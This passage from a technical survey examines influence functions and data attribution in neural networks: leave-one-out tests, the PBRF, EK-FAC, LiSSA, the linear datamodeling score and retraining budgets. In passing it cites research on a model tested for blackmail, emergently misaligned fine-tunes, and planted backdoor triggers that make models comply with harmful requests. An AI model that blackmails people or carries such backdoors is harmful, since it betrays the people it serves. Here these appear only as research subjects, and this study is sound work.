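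Their data selection experiment comes closer to attribution in language models. They scored pre-training data with models of various sizes, then trained the 760-million-parameter model on data selected by those scores. Every selection beat a random one on the target tests, but the benefit began to shrink once the scoring model used a quarter of the compute of the 760-million-parameter model. So scores for choosing examples may carry over across a much smaller gap in model size than average losses do.

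Some evidence suggests that the influential examples change with model size. Chang and colleagues looked for the training text behind factual answers from models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The passages with the highest influence scores stated the fact more often in the larger models, while in the smaller ones they more often did something else, such as mention one of the names.

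None of this work measured traits, and a small model may lack a trait for reasons unrelated to its data. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that Olmo didn't blackmail anyone in their test because it wasn't capable enough. Its reasoning almost never mentioned the opportunity for blackmail. If a model isn't capable enough to blackmail anyone, retraining it on altered data can't show which examples encourage blackmail.

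Differences in earlier training are another obstacle. Luo and colleagues ran the same interventions on four models from three families and found that the effects developed differently over training, which they think may reflect differences in the models' pre-training data. A smaller model from the same family usually shares more of the large model's pre-training. The direct check is to rank the examples with the small model, remove the top-ranked ones from the large model's data, and compare the effect with that of removing the examples the large model ranks highest.

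### A few more steps from the final model

Sometimes the experimenter has only the final model, without the original training code or checkpoints. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the experimenter then has to measure the finished model's sensitivity to an example, by training it further, rather than the example's contribution to the model, which retraining would measure. The contribution can be large and the sensitivity small if the model learned a habit from the example early in training and no longer responds to it.

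To measure sensitivity, they continue training from the final parameters $\hat\theta$, once on the full data $D$ and once without example $z$, and compare the results:

$$a(z)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[f\big(\hat\theta+\Delta\theta(D\setminus z,\,\xi)\big)-f\big(\hat\theta+\Delta\theta(D,\,\xi)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in parameters from the extra training, and $\xi$ represents random choices such as the order of the data. The second term is needed because a model that hasn't converged keeps changing even on its original data. A positive value means that leaving $z$ out raises $f$, which is the opposite of the sign convention used for influence scores above.

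Short runs of this kind are close to what gradient-based methods compute. If the extra training is brief, we can approximate the summed loss by its gradient and add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$ for moving away from $\hat\theta$. Leaving out $z$ then shifts the parameters by $\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, which gives

$$a(z)\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

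This is the plain gradient dot product, apart from its scale. Including the curvature gives the influence function, which has $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $1/\lambda$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the summed loss.

Wei and colleagues tested eight attribution methods against the results of further training on tables, images and text. They left out one example at a time, using 100 examples for each table data set and 50 each for the images and the text, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Gradient dot products often agreed well with the first few steps of training but less well as training went on. Most influence functions agreed more steadily, but never as closely as gradient dot products did at their peak. All the methods did much worse on images and on BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, than on tables. Averaging over more seeds improved the agreement,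 and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20. Using 20 seeds instead of 100 would cut the text experiment from 5,000 short training runs to 1,000.

Chang and colleagues tested influence with a single training step. For each of 5,415 facts, they retrieved ten passages, trained the final checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model for one step on each passage, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Among 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, those ranked highest by TrackStar, their gradient-based method, raised that probability by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for sentences found by keyword search and 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact. Evidently, the sentences that most increase the probability of the correct answer are not always the ones that state the fact.

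The single-step test favours gradient-based methods by construction. One step of plain gradient descent on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes $f$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla f^\top\nabla L(z)$, so the test measures roughly what a gradient dot product predicts. It can still expose a bad method. When Chang and colleagues searched the model's whole pre-training corpus with dot products, without normalising for gradient size, they often retrieved long, irrelevant passages, and the average gain was 0.04%, compared with 2.11% for TrackStar.

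The test also adds an example rather than removing one. An extra step on a polite refusal may make refusals more likely even if the model would have learned to refuse without any such example. For a trait, one can take a step on a batch of top-ranked examples and another on a random batch, then compare the changes in $f$. If the top-ranked batch has no advantage, there is little reason to start longer runs. Even an advantage does not show what removing those examples would do. How closely further training resembles training from the start also depends on whether the run begins from the finished model (a warm start) or the original starting point (a cold start).

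### Narrow fine-tunes as positive controls

Another way to save compute is to use a positive control that trains quickly, such as a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of risky financial advice. But such models differ from ordinary assistants in a way that makes attribution easier.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including six with emergent misalignment. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in response to unrelated prompts. They then had an agent based on GPT-5 work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. The agent identified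 the general purpose of 91% of the models when given these traces and five test prompts, but only 39% when given fifty prompts and no traces.

They suspect that the trace comes from overfitting to what all the fine-tuning examples have in common. If every document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making words about baking more likely in every context. When they undid the change in activations along the direction of the trace, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose, while the loss on ordinary text fell in two of the three models they tested.

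The traces fade when the data become more varied. Minder and colleagues took 40,000 documents that teach false facts and mixed in between 4,000 and 80,000 pieces of web text. Adding 4,000 pieces already weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. One model also learned the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace.

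Narrow data gives activation-based scorers a large advantage. If the change in activations from fine-tuning mostly reflects the subject of the bad examples, activation similarity will give every document on that subject a high score, and the method can pass the test by detecting a subject such as finance rather than the trait. In the usual controls, the bad examples also make up a large share of the data, and the original model hardly shows the trait. A broad trait such as arguing both sides has no subject that identifies its sources, may draw on examples throughout the data, and may partly predate fine-tuning.

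Rosser and Lee's positive control, which mixes 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, lies in between. Mixing at this ratio should weaken the traces, though Minder and colleagues measured this effect only for false facts. A reader or a judge can still tell the two halves apart by their subject. Success on this control shows that the code, retraining and evaluation can detect a large effect. A harder control would spread the bad examples over many subjects and make them a few per cent of the data. Goodfire's researchers studied a still more realistic case in OLMo 2, where the behaviour arose from published training data that nobody had deliberately poisoned.

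### What the retraining takes

Suppose one run, such as training a LoRA adapter on a small sample, takes two GPU-hours. Under the assumptions of the previous section, a removal test of one trait, one method and one removal level can detect a 5-point effect with eight runs per condition and 1,570 answers per run. The test needs eight runs with targeted removals, eight with random removals, and five on the unchanged data to estimate the noise between runs, for a total of 21 runs and 42 GPU-hours.

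The unchanged runs can't replace the random removals, because deleting data while keeping the number of epochs (passes over the data) fixed also reduces the number of training steps. *LoRIF* (2026) points this out in an experiment on GPT-2.

An LDS test needs more runs because it estimates a correlation across models. Quirke and colleagues did 400 retraining runs of GPT-2 and found an average LDS of 0.257 for EK-FAC over 50 test texts. A trait usually has a single target function, so its LDS can't be averaged in this way. With $m$ retrained models, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, and detecting a true value of 0.257 with 80% power takes about 120 models. For an LDS test, training on a new subset is more useful than repeating an old subset with a second seed.

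| Test | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control: four conditions, three seeds | 12 | 24 |
| Removal: one trait, one method, one level | 21 | 42 |
| Removal: seven traits, four methods, two levels, one run each | 59 | 118 |
| The same with eight runs per condition | 469 | 938 |
| LDS with 120 subsets | 120 | 240 |
| LDS with 400 subsets | 400 | 800 |

The positive control has four conditions: no removal, random removal, removal of the known bad examples and removal of the top-ranked examples. Three seeds are enough only because the effect should be large. In the broad removal study, all traits and methods share the random and unchanged runs, but each combination of trait and method needs its own targeted runs. A Bonferroni correction for 56 tests would roughly double the number of targeted runs again.

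By contrast, the experimenter can reuse the LDS models for any number of traits and methods, because the choice of subsets doesn't depend on the scores. The LDS models also take less work to evaluate if the experimenter measures only $f$, whereas the 21-run removal test requires about 33,000 sampled and judged answers.

The same tests on 100 times as much data would take about 200 GPU-hours per run, or 4,200 for the single removal test and 24,000 for the LDS with 120 subsets. With 100 GPU-hours and the small run, an experimenter can complete the positive control and one removal test, with 34 hours left over. Using all 100 hours for an LDS test instead would allow 50 subsets and give a standard error of 0.14, too large to reliably distinguish a score of 0.26 from zero.

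## Checking the approximation against real changes in parameters and loss

The narrowest test of an influence function is to remove one training example, retrain the model, and check whether the parameters and the loss on a test example change as the formula predicts. This test doesn't measure traits, so it needs no judge or sampled answers, and any mismatch must come from the approximation or from noise in training.

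### Leave-one-out tests

Koh and Liang ran this test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images and picked a test image that the model misclassified. They took the 500 training images with the largest influence on that image's loss, in either direction, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the images. It hadn't converged after 500,000 steps, which violates the assumptions of the derivation, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

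The result for the network is easy to overrate. Koh and Liang continued training from the trained weights for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch. They also removed only images with large predicted effects, which are easier to distinguish from noise than the effects of ordinary images.

Basu, Pope and Feizi, however, found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that influence estimates in deep networks often failed to predict the effect of retraining. Accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the method of approximating the inverse Hessian, and the choice of test example. It improved with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more like a bowl with a single lowest point.

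### Five sources of the mismatch

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the difference between retraining and the influence estimate into five parts. They moved from one to the other by changing one thing at a time, and measured how much each change shifted the network's outputs on the training data.

The *warm-start gap* is the difference between the results of retraining without an example from the original initial weights (a cold start) and from the trained weights (a warm start). Both runs reach the same minimum if the loss is strongly convex, because it has only one. A neural network's loss has many minima, so the result depends on where training starts. Suppose one document contains a phone number that appears nowhere else. A model trained from scratch without that document never learns the number, but if a model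 has already learned it, little in the other documents would train it to forget the number. In a test that repeats only SFT, a cold start begins from the checkpoint saved before SFT, not from random weights.

The *proximity gap* comes from damping. To make the Hessian invertible, experimenters add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal, which has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. With $\lambda=0.1$, the predicted move shrinks by about 1% in a direction of curvature 10, but by about 91% in a direction of curvature 0.01.

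The *non-convergence gap* arises because most training stops before the model converges. If training then continues without one example, most of the change in the parameters comes from the extra training rather than from removing the example. The influence estimate leaves out the effect of this extra training, which Bae and colleagues regard as a nuisance. They argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect.

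The remaining parts are errors in the ordinary sense. *Linearisation error* comes from treating the true response as linear when it is curved, and *solver error* comes from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from each model's training data. In logistic regression, all five parts were small. In multilayer perceptrons, an autoencoder, convolutional networks and a two-layer transformer language model, the three gaps were larger than the two errors, usually by at least a factor of ten. In the transformer, which they trained for only ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

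### The proximal Bregman response function

These results suggest that the influence estimate is a good approximation to something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues called this the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write $\theta^s$ for the final parameters, converged or not, and $h(\theta,x_i)$ for the model's outputs on training input $x_i$. When the weight of example $z$ changes by $\epsilon$, the PBRF is

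$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The sum keeps the model's outputs close to what they were. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence. If $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the model outputs $y$, it measures how far the loss at the new outputs lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old outputs $y^s$:

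$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

For the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, the correct label cancels out of this expression, and $D_i$ becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted distributions. The sum therefore penalises any change in the predictions, whether the old ones were right or wrong. The term $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ represents the change in the data. For a removal, $\epsilon=-1/N$, so this term falls as the loss on $z$ rises. The last term is the damping penalty.

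At $\epsilon=0$ the minimum is $\theta^s$ itself, because any move raises the penalties. Training therefore doesn't need to have converged. The second derivative of the sum at $\theta^s$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix

$$G=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^\top\,\nabla^2\ell_i\,J_i,$$

where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs on $x_i$ with respect to the parameters. Differentiating the minimum condition, as in the original derivation, gives

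$$\frac{d\theta_{\text{PBRF}}}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

This is the formula that most implementations approximate. $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G+\lambda I$ is always invertible when $\lambda$ is positive.

On MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with the actual changes in test loss under cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF. The table gives the rank correlations.

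| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deleted examples per network, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.23. None of the cold-start correlations differs detectably from zero. Among the warm starts, AlexNet's correlation is clearly positive, but VGG13's is negative and almost as large in magnitude.

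An estimate can match the PBRF but fail to predict the result of retraining, because the PBRF starts from the finished model and limits changes to its outputs on other examples. Slightly adjusting a model that has already learned from an example may not produce the same model as training without that example. Suppose an early SFT example pushes a model towards apologetic answers, and this affects what it learns from later examples. Retraining without the early example would remove that effect, but the PBRF keeps the model's outputs on the later examples nearly fixed.

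More damping can also raise the correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from retraining. Bae and colleagues found that a larger $\lambda$ reduced the linearisation error, because the parameters stayed closer to $\theta^s$, and the solver error, because the linear system became easier to solve accurately. But it widened the proximity gap.

### How far the validation of EK-FAC goes

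EK-FAC adds its own error by simplifying the curvature. Grosse and colleagues checked it against the PBRF instead of retrained models, because repeated retraining would have taken too much compute and, in their view, influence functions don't approximate the effect of retraining.

They began with small networks on tables and images, where they could solve the PBRF objective to convergence. For each test example, they computed the influence of 500 random training examples and correlated it with the PBRF, then averaged the correlations over ten test examples. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, an older method that approximates the product with the inverse curvature by repeating a simple update, and both did better than the plain gradient dot product. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster when there were several targets, because LiSSA has to start again for each one.

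They then repeated the comparison on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five prompts with fixed completions. The methods ranked in the same order. For this model they could only approximate the PBRF, by running many optimiser steps, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from error in that approximation.

The same paper applies EK-FAC to models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters, but the largest model in its numerical check has 810 million. Nobody had compared the estimates for the 52-billion-parameter model with the PBRF or with retraining. The influential passages for that model were often obviously related to the prompt in theme, which makes the scores plausible but is little evidence of their accuracy. Grosse and colleagues also counted only the multilayer perceptron parameters in each layer and studied only pre-trained models. They acknowledge that they didn't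 test how well the PBRF reflects training, and they expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits.

In a trait test, this check is much easier for a LoRA adapter than for 52 billion parameters. The experimenter can minimise the PBRF objective for a few dozen examples or groups of examples and compare the resulting changes in $f$ with the EK-FAC scores.

### How long an influence prediction holds

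Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), traced the main problem to the path training takes and showed that the lack of convexity matters less than most accounts assume. If the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point (where the gradient is zero), a slightly altered loss has a stationary point nearby, and the influence function correctly approximates the change in parameters between the two. But retraining is not guaranteed to reach that nearby point.

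To see why, consider how an altered weight carries through a training run. Let $v_t$ be the derivative of the parameters after $t$ steps with respect to the extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z$. For gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_t$,

$$v_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,v_t-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss at step $t$. Each step adds a new effect of $z$ and also multiplies the old ones. In directions of positive curvature, earlier differences shrink as long as the learning rate is small. In directions of negative curvature, they grow. Schioppa and colleagues found a curvature of about −5 in one direction of their image classifier. At a learning rate of 0.01, a difference in such a direction would grow by 5% per step, or about 130-fold over 100 steps.

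They also proved an upper bound on the distance between the two runs:

$$\lVert\theta_{\epsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\rVert\le C\epsilon S\big(1+e^{2AS}\big),\qquad S=\sum_{t<T}\eta_t .$$

The constant $C$ limits how much the altered weight changes the gradient, and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. An upper bound doesn't prove that runs diverge, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance between them. They continued training BERT on film reviews and a ResNet on small photographs, with extra weight on 16 examples and the same batch order in every run. In both models, the distance grew exponentially with the summed learning rate, quickly at first and then more slowly.

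To measure how this affects predictions, they lowered the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and recorded the loss on 16 test examples at each further training step. At each step, they correlated the 512 actual changes in loss with the influence scores computed at the starting checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, fell quickly and then fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high and declined steadily. The correlation also faded for T5, another pre-trained language model.

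They conclude that influence functions can predict what happens over a limited number of further training steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them. This conclusion is best supported for individual runs. Most influence functions did better in Wei and colleagues' tests, which averaged over 100 seeds. Averaging can reveal a small systematic effect that divergence hides in a single run. This is another reason to compare several seeds in a trait test, and to measure $f$ at intermediate checkpoints as well as at the end. If a targeted removal lowers $f$ early in training but not at the end, that suggests fading. If the removal has no effect at any checkpoint, fading doesn't explain the failure.

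### Comparing predicted and actual parameter changes

The influence function predicts a change in the parameters before it predicts a change in $f$, and an experimenter who has retrained a model can check the two separately. For a removed set $S$, the predicted change is

$$\widehat{\Delta}=\frac1N\sum_{z\in S}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

The actual change is $\Delta=\theta_{-S}-\theta^s$, where both models use the same seed. The cosine similarity and the norm ratio compare them:

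$$\cos(\widehat\Delta,\Delta)=\frac{\widehat\Delta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\widehat\Delta\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert},\qquad \rho=\frac{\lVert\widehat\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

A cosine near 1 means the formula predicted the direction correctly. A norm ratio of 0.2 means the parameters moved five times as far as predicted.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the distance between two models trained on the same full data with different seeds. If two such models are 3 units apart, and a model retrained without $S$ is also 3 units from the original, most of $\Delta$ may be noise. Suppose the removal causes a true shift of length 1, and noise adds a shift of length 3 at right angles to it. A perfect prediction of the true shift then has a cosine with $\Delta$ of only $1/\sqrt{1+9}=0.32$, and the norm ratio is also 0.32. Averaging $\Delta$ over nine independent pairs of runs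 reduces the noise to length 1 and raises this cosine to 0.71.

Low cosines can still be informative. Two random directions in a space of a million dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.001, so a cosine of 0.05 can't be due to chance alignment. But it can come from changes that all removals share, such as the effect of a shorter run, so the experimenter should also compute the cosine between $\widehat\Delta$ and the change after a random removal. The prediction captures something specific to $S$ only if its cosine with the targeted change is clearly higher than its cosine with the random one.

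For LoRA, the comparison should use the products $BA$. Many pairs of matrices $B$ and $A$ have the same product, so two adapters can have very different entries but change the network identically. The formula $\widehat{\Delta B}\,A+B\,\widehat{\Delta A}$ converts predicted changes in the factors into a predicted change in the product.

The last step connects the parameters to the target function through three numbers:

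- $\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top\widehat\Delta$, the change in $f$ that the influence scores predict;
- $\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top\Delta$, the change in $f$ that a straight-line extrapolation gives for the actual parameter change;
- $f(\theta_{-S})-f(\theta^s)$, the actual change in $f$.

Suppose the influence estimate is −0.20, the linear extrapolation from the actual parameter change is −0.05, and the actual change in $f$ is −0.06. The extrapolation is close to the actual change in $f$, so the error comes mainly from the predicted parameter change. If the three values are instead −0.20, −0.19 and −0.02, the predicted parameter change was accurate along the gradient of $f$, but $f$ is too nonlinear over that distance for the extrapolation to work. A better approximation of the training loss's curvature could help in the first case but not in the second.

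All this takes no further training, because a removal test already produces the models. The experimenter only has to save the adapters.

### A negative result on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they largely do not. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, using rank-4 LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers. They compared the gradient dot product with two approximate influence functions, LiSSA with ten iterations and DataInf, which averages the inverses of the individual examples' curvature matrices instead of inverting their average. They also tested representation similarity, which compares activations at the last token in the final layer.

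They tested the methods on three tasks. In the first, they mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones, and checked whether the methods traced a harmful output back to the harmful examples. In the second, the methods had to match test examples to training examples of the same class, for emotions in short texts, ways of rewriting a sentence, and types of arithmetic problem. In the third, they planted one, three or five backdoor triggers, which are phrases that make the model comply with harmful requests, and checked whether the methods found training examples with the same trigger as the test example. The table shows the percentage of the time that the top-ranked example was of the right kind for Llama 2.

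| Task | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the mixture | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 25% | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, five classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence rewriting, ten classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
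| One trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Three triggers | 32.7 | 37.0 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

Mistral's results were similar. But the top-ranked example alone is a poor guide to the effect of a removal, which deletes many examples. Li and colleagues also report coverage, the share of the N correct examples that appear in a method's top N. On the mixture with 8% harmful data, representation similarity had a coverage of 51.3% for Llama 2 and 16.1% for Mistral, so its top 20 examples included about ten harmful ones for Llama 2 and three for Mistral. The influence methods found two or three for both models, so representation similarity had almost no advantage on Mistral.

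Most of these tests check the rankings against the examples' categories, not against the results of retraining. For the harmful data, the categories are a reasonable substitute. Llama 2 complied with 90.5% of harmful requests after training on the mixture, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless data alone, so the harmful examples as a group were clearly responsible. But for emotions or sentence rewriting, an example from another class could also be influential. Li and colleagues did one retraining experiment, fine-tuning new models on only the top-ranked examples. For emotions and sentence rewriting, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models than those chosen by the influence methods. For arithmetic, the models trained on each method's examples did about as well as those trained on the full data.

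#### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues first blame the approximation of the inverse Hessian. They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA model has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions, so $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$ and the influence function reduces to the gradient dot product. This fits their results, in which LiSSA and the dot product were often nearly identical. But low rank alone doesn't make $I/\lambda$ a good approximation. In a direction with curvature 10 and $\lambda=0.1$, the correct factor is about 0.1, whereas $I/\lambda$ gives 10. The approximation holds only where the curvature is small compared with $\lambda$, and language models tend to have large gradients in the few directions where the curvature is high.

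Their LiSSA setting is a more likely reason for the similarity. To approximate $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, LiSSA starts from $r_0=v$ and repeats

$$r_j=v+\big(I-\alpha(G+\lambda I)\big)r_{j-1},$$

with a small step size $\alpha$. After only a few steps, $r_j$ still points roughly along $v$ in all but the steepest directions, which gives the gradient dot product again. Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of iterations, and Li and colleagues used ten. They also didn't test EK-FAC. Their first explanation therefore applies to the implementations they chose more than to influence functions in general.

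Their second explanation is that nobody can tell when fine-tuning has converged. Across checkpoints, DataInf and the gradient product had low and unstable accuracy, while representation similarity's accuracy stayed high. The PBRF doesn't require convergence, but it depends on the checkpoint. With up to 50 passes over at most 250 examples, the model may have fitted the harmful answers so well that their gradients had almost vanished. An influence function computed at that point would give the harmful examples low scores, even though they had caused the behaviour earlier. This might also explain the 0.1% in the table. A random choice would be right 8% of the time, so something must have pushed harmless examples to the top, perhaps a few with unusually large gradients.

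The explanation they consider most fundamental is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. They compared the original Llama 2 with models trained on harmless, harmful and mixed data:

| Models compared | Difference in compliance with harmful requests (points) | Distance between parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original and harmless | 0.24 | 0.13 |
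| Original and harmful | 90.71 | 0.13 |
| Original and mixed | 90.24 | 0.11 |
| Harmless and harmful | 90.47 | 0.18 |
| Harmless and mixed | 90.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Training on harmless data moved the parameters as far as training on harmful data did, but left the behaviour almost unchanged. In another experiment, the parameters kept moving after the model's performance had levelled off.

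#### Does this undermine the definition of influence?

The table shows that the length of a parameter change is a poor guide to behaviour, but an influence score for a target function $f$ doesn't use the length. The score is the dot product of $\nabla f$ with the predicted parameter change, so it counts only the part of the change that affects $f$ to first order. If two changes both have length 0.13, one along $\nabla f$ and the other at right angles to it, their first-order effects on $f$ are $0.13\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ and zero. The finding would be a serious objection to ranking examples by how far they move the parameters, but Li and colleagues' own formula for test loss doesn't rank them that way.

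The distances are a hint that the harmless and harmful models' parameters changed in directions at right angles to each other. Each model is 0.13 from the original, and they are 0.18 apart, which matches $\sqrt{0.13^2+0.13^2}=0.18$. The harmful and mixed models behave alike, yet they are 0.16 apart, no closer than the harmless and mixed models. Either the behaviour depends on a small part of the parameter change, or much of the distance is noise. The table can't be used to distinguish these explanations because it includes no pair of models trained on the same data with different seeds.

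A weaker version of the claim does hold for traits, since an accurate prediction of $f$ can still be a bad prediction of how often the model complies. That is a problem with the target function, not with the definition of influence. Li and colleagues' results are still a fair warning about these methods as people commonly use them. With small fine-tuning sets and approximations that take little compute, the examples ranked most influential can be worse than a random choice.

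### What agreement with the PBRF is worth

Agreement with the PBRF may be of little use to someone who wants to know how a model would turn out with different training data, because the PBRF describes a small adjustment to a finished model. For the multilayer perceptron on MNIST, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the PBRF but only 0.01 with retraining.

Bae and colleagues reply that many applications don't depend on retraining. For instance, the PBRF can identify mislabelled examples without predicting what a retrained model would be like. This is a good defence of influence functions for debugging, but not for trait attribution, where the claim under test is about retrained models. Their point about extended training is more relevant. A removal test that trains every model for the same number of steps separates the effect of the data from the effect of longer training.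 This largely removes that part of the mismatch, but the warm-start and proximity gaps remain.

Schioppa and colleagues accept the objection, and they criticise the PBRF account for relying on convexity, which their own analysis doesn't need. They instead use influence estimates to correct wrong predictions. For each one, they took the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the right answer for the test example, and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. With the ResNet, the success rate rose by only 2%. The method changes a finished model's behaviour, but the experiments don't show whether the model would have made the error without those examples.

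The PBRF is still useful for finding out why a prediction failed. If the scores differ from the PBRF, the cause may be the curvature approximation, the solver, a mistake in the code or linearisation error. Repeating the comparison with a smaller $\epsilon$ helps to tell these apart, because only the linearisation error shrinks relative to the predicted change. If the scores match the PBRF but not the retraining results, more accurate curvature won't fix the mismatch, and the experimenter should consider a method that follows the training run.

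Removing hundreds of examples instead of one makes the effect easier to detect above the noise between runs, but it also makes the approximation less accurate. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap widened as they removed a larger share of the data. Only retraining on large subsets can show whether the easier detection outweighs these larger errors. Quirke and colleagues measured a modest average LDS of 0.257 for EK-FAC on GPT-2, which is evidence that scores designed to match the PBRF can carry some information about retrained language models.

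## Computing a linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well summed influence scores rank the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. The output can be a loss, the target function or a trait score. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed this test to judge attribution methods by how well they predict the effects of changing the training data. They thought inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye was too subjective and unreliable.

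### The calculation

Let $\tau_i$ be the influence score of training example $z_i$, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the $N$ training examples on which each model is retrained.

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, each with $\alpha N$ examples.
2. Train a model on each subset from the same starting checkpoint, and measure its output $y_j$.
3. Predict the order of the outputs by summing the scores of the included examples, $g_j=\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau_i$.
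4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the measured outputs.
5. If there are several outputs, such as the losses on different test texts, repeat steps 3 and 4 for each and average the correlations.

The influence function subtracts the scores of the removed examples, while step 3 adds up the scores of the included ones. Both rank the subsets in the same order, because the removed and included scores always add up to the same total. The subsets need to be the same size, or the sums would partly reflect how many examples each subset contains.

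Suppose five models retrained on random subsets show a trait at the following rates:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Trait score | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 5 | 34% | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 22% | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 4 | 26% | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0.5 | 3 | 29% | 4 | −1 |

With $d_j$ as the difference in rank, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{5\times 24}=0.9.$$

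Five subsets are far too few to trust a correlation of 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders of the subsets, five give a correlation at least that high, so worthless scores would do this well about 4% of the time. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 models, even when the score is averaged over many test examples.

### Datamodels and TRAK

The LDS grew out of *Datamodels*, in which Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used retrained models to learn influence scores, not just to test them. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For each target image, they then fitted a linear regression that predicted a model's margin from 50,000 zeros and ones marking which images it was trained on. The margin is how much higher the model scored the correct label than the next best one. They chose it over a simple right or wrong because it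 also reflects how confident the model was.

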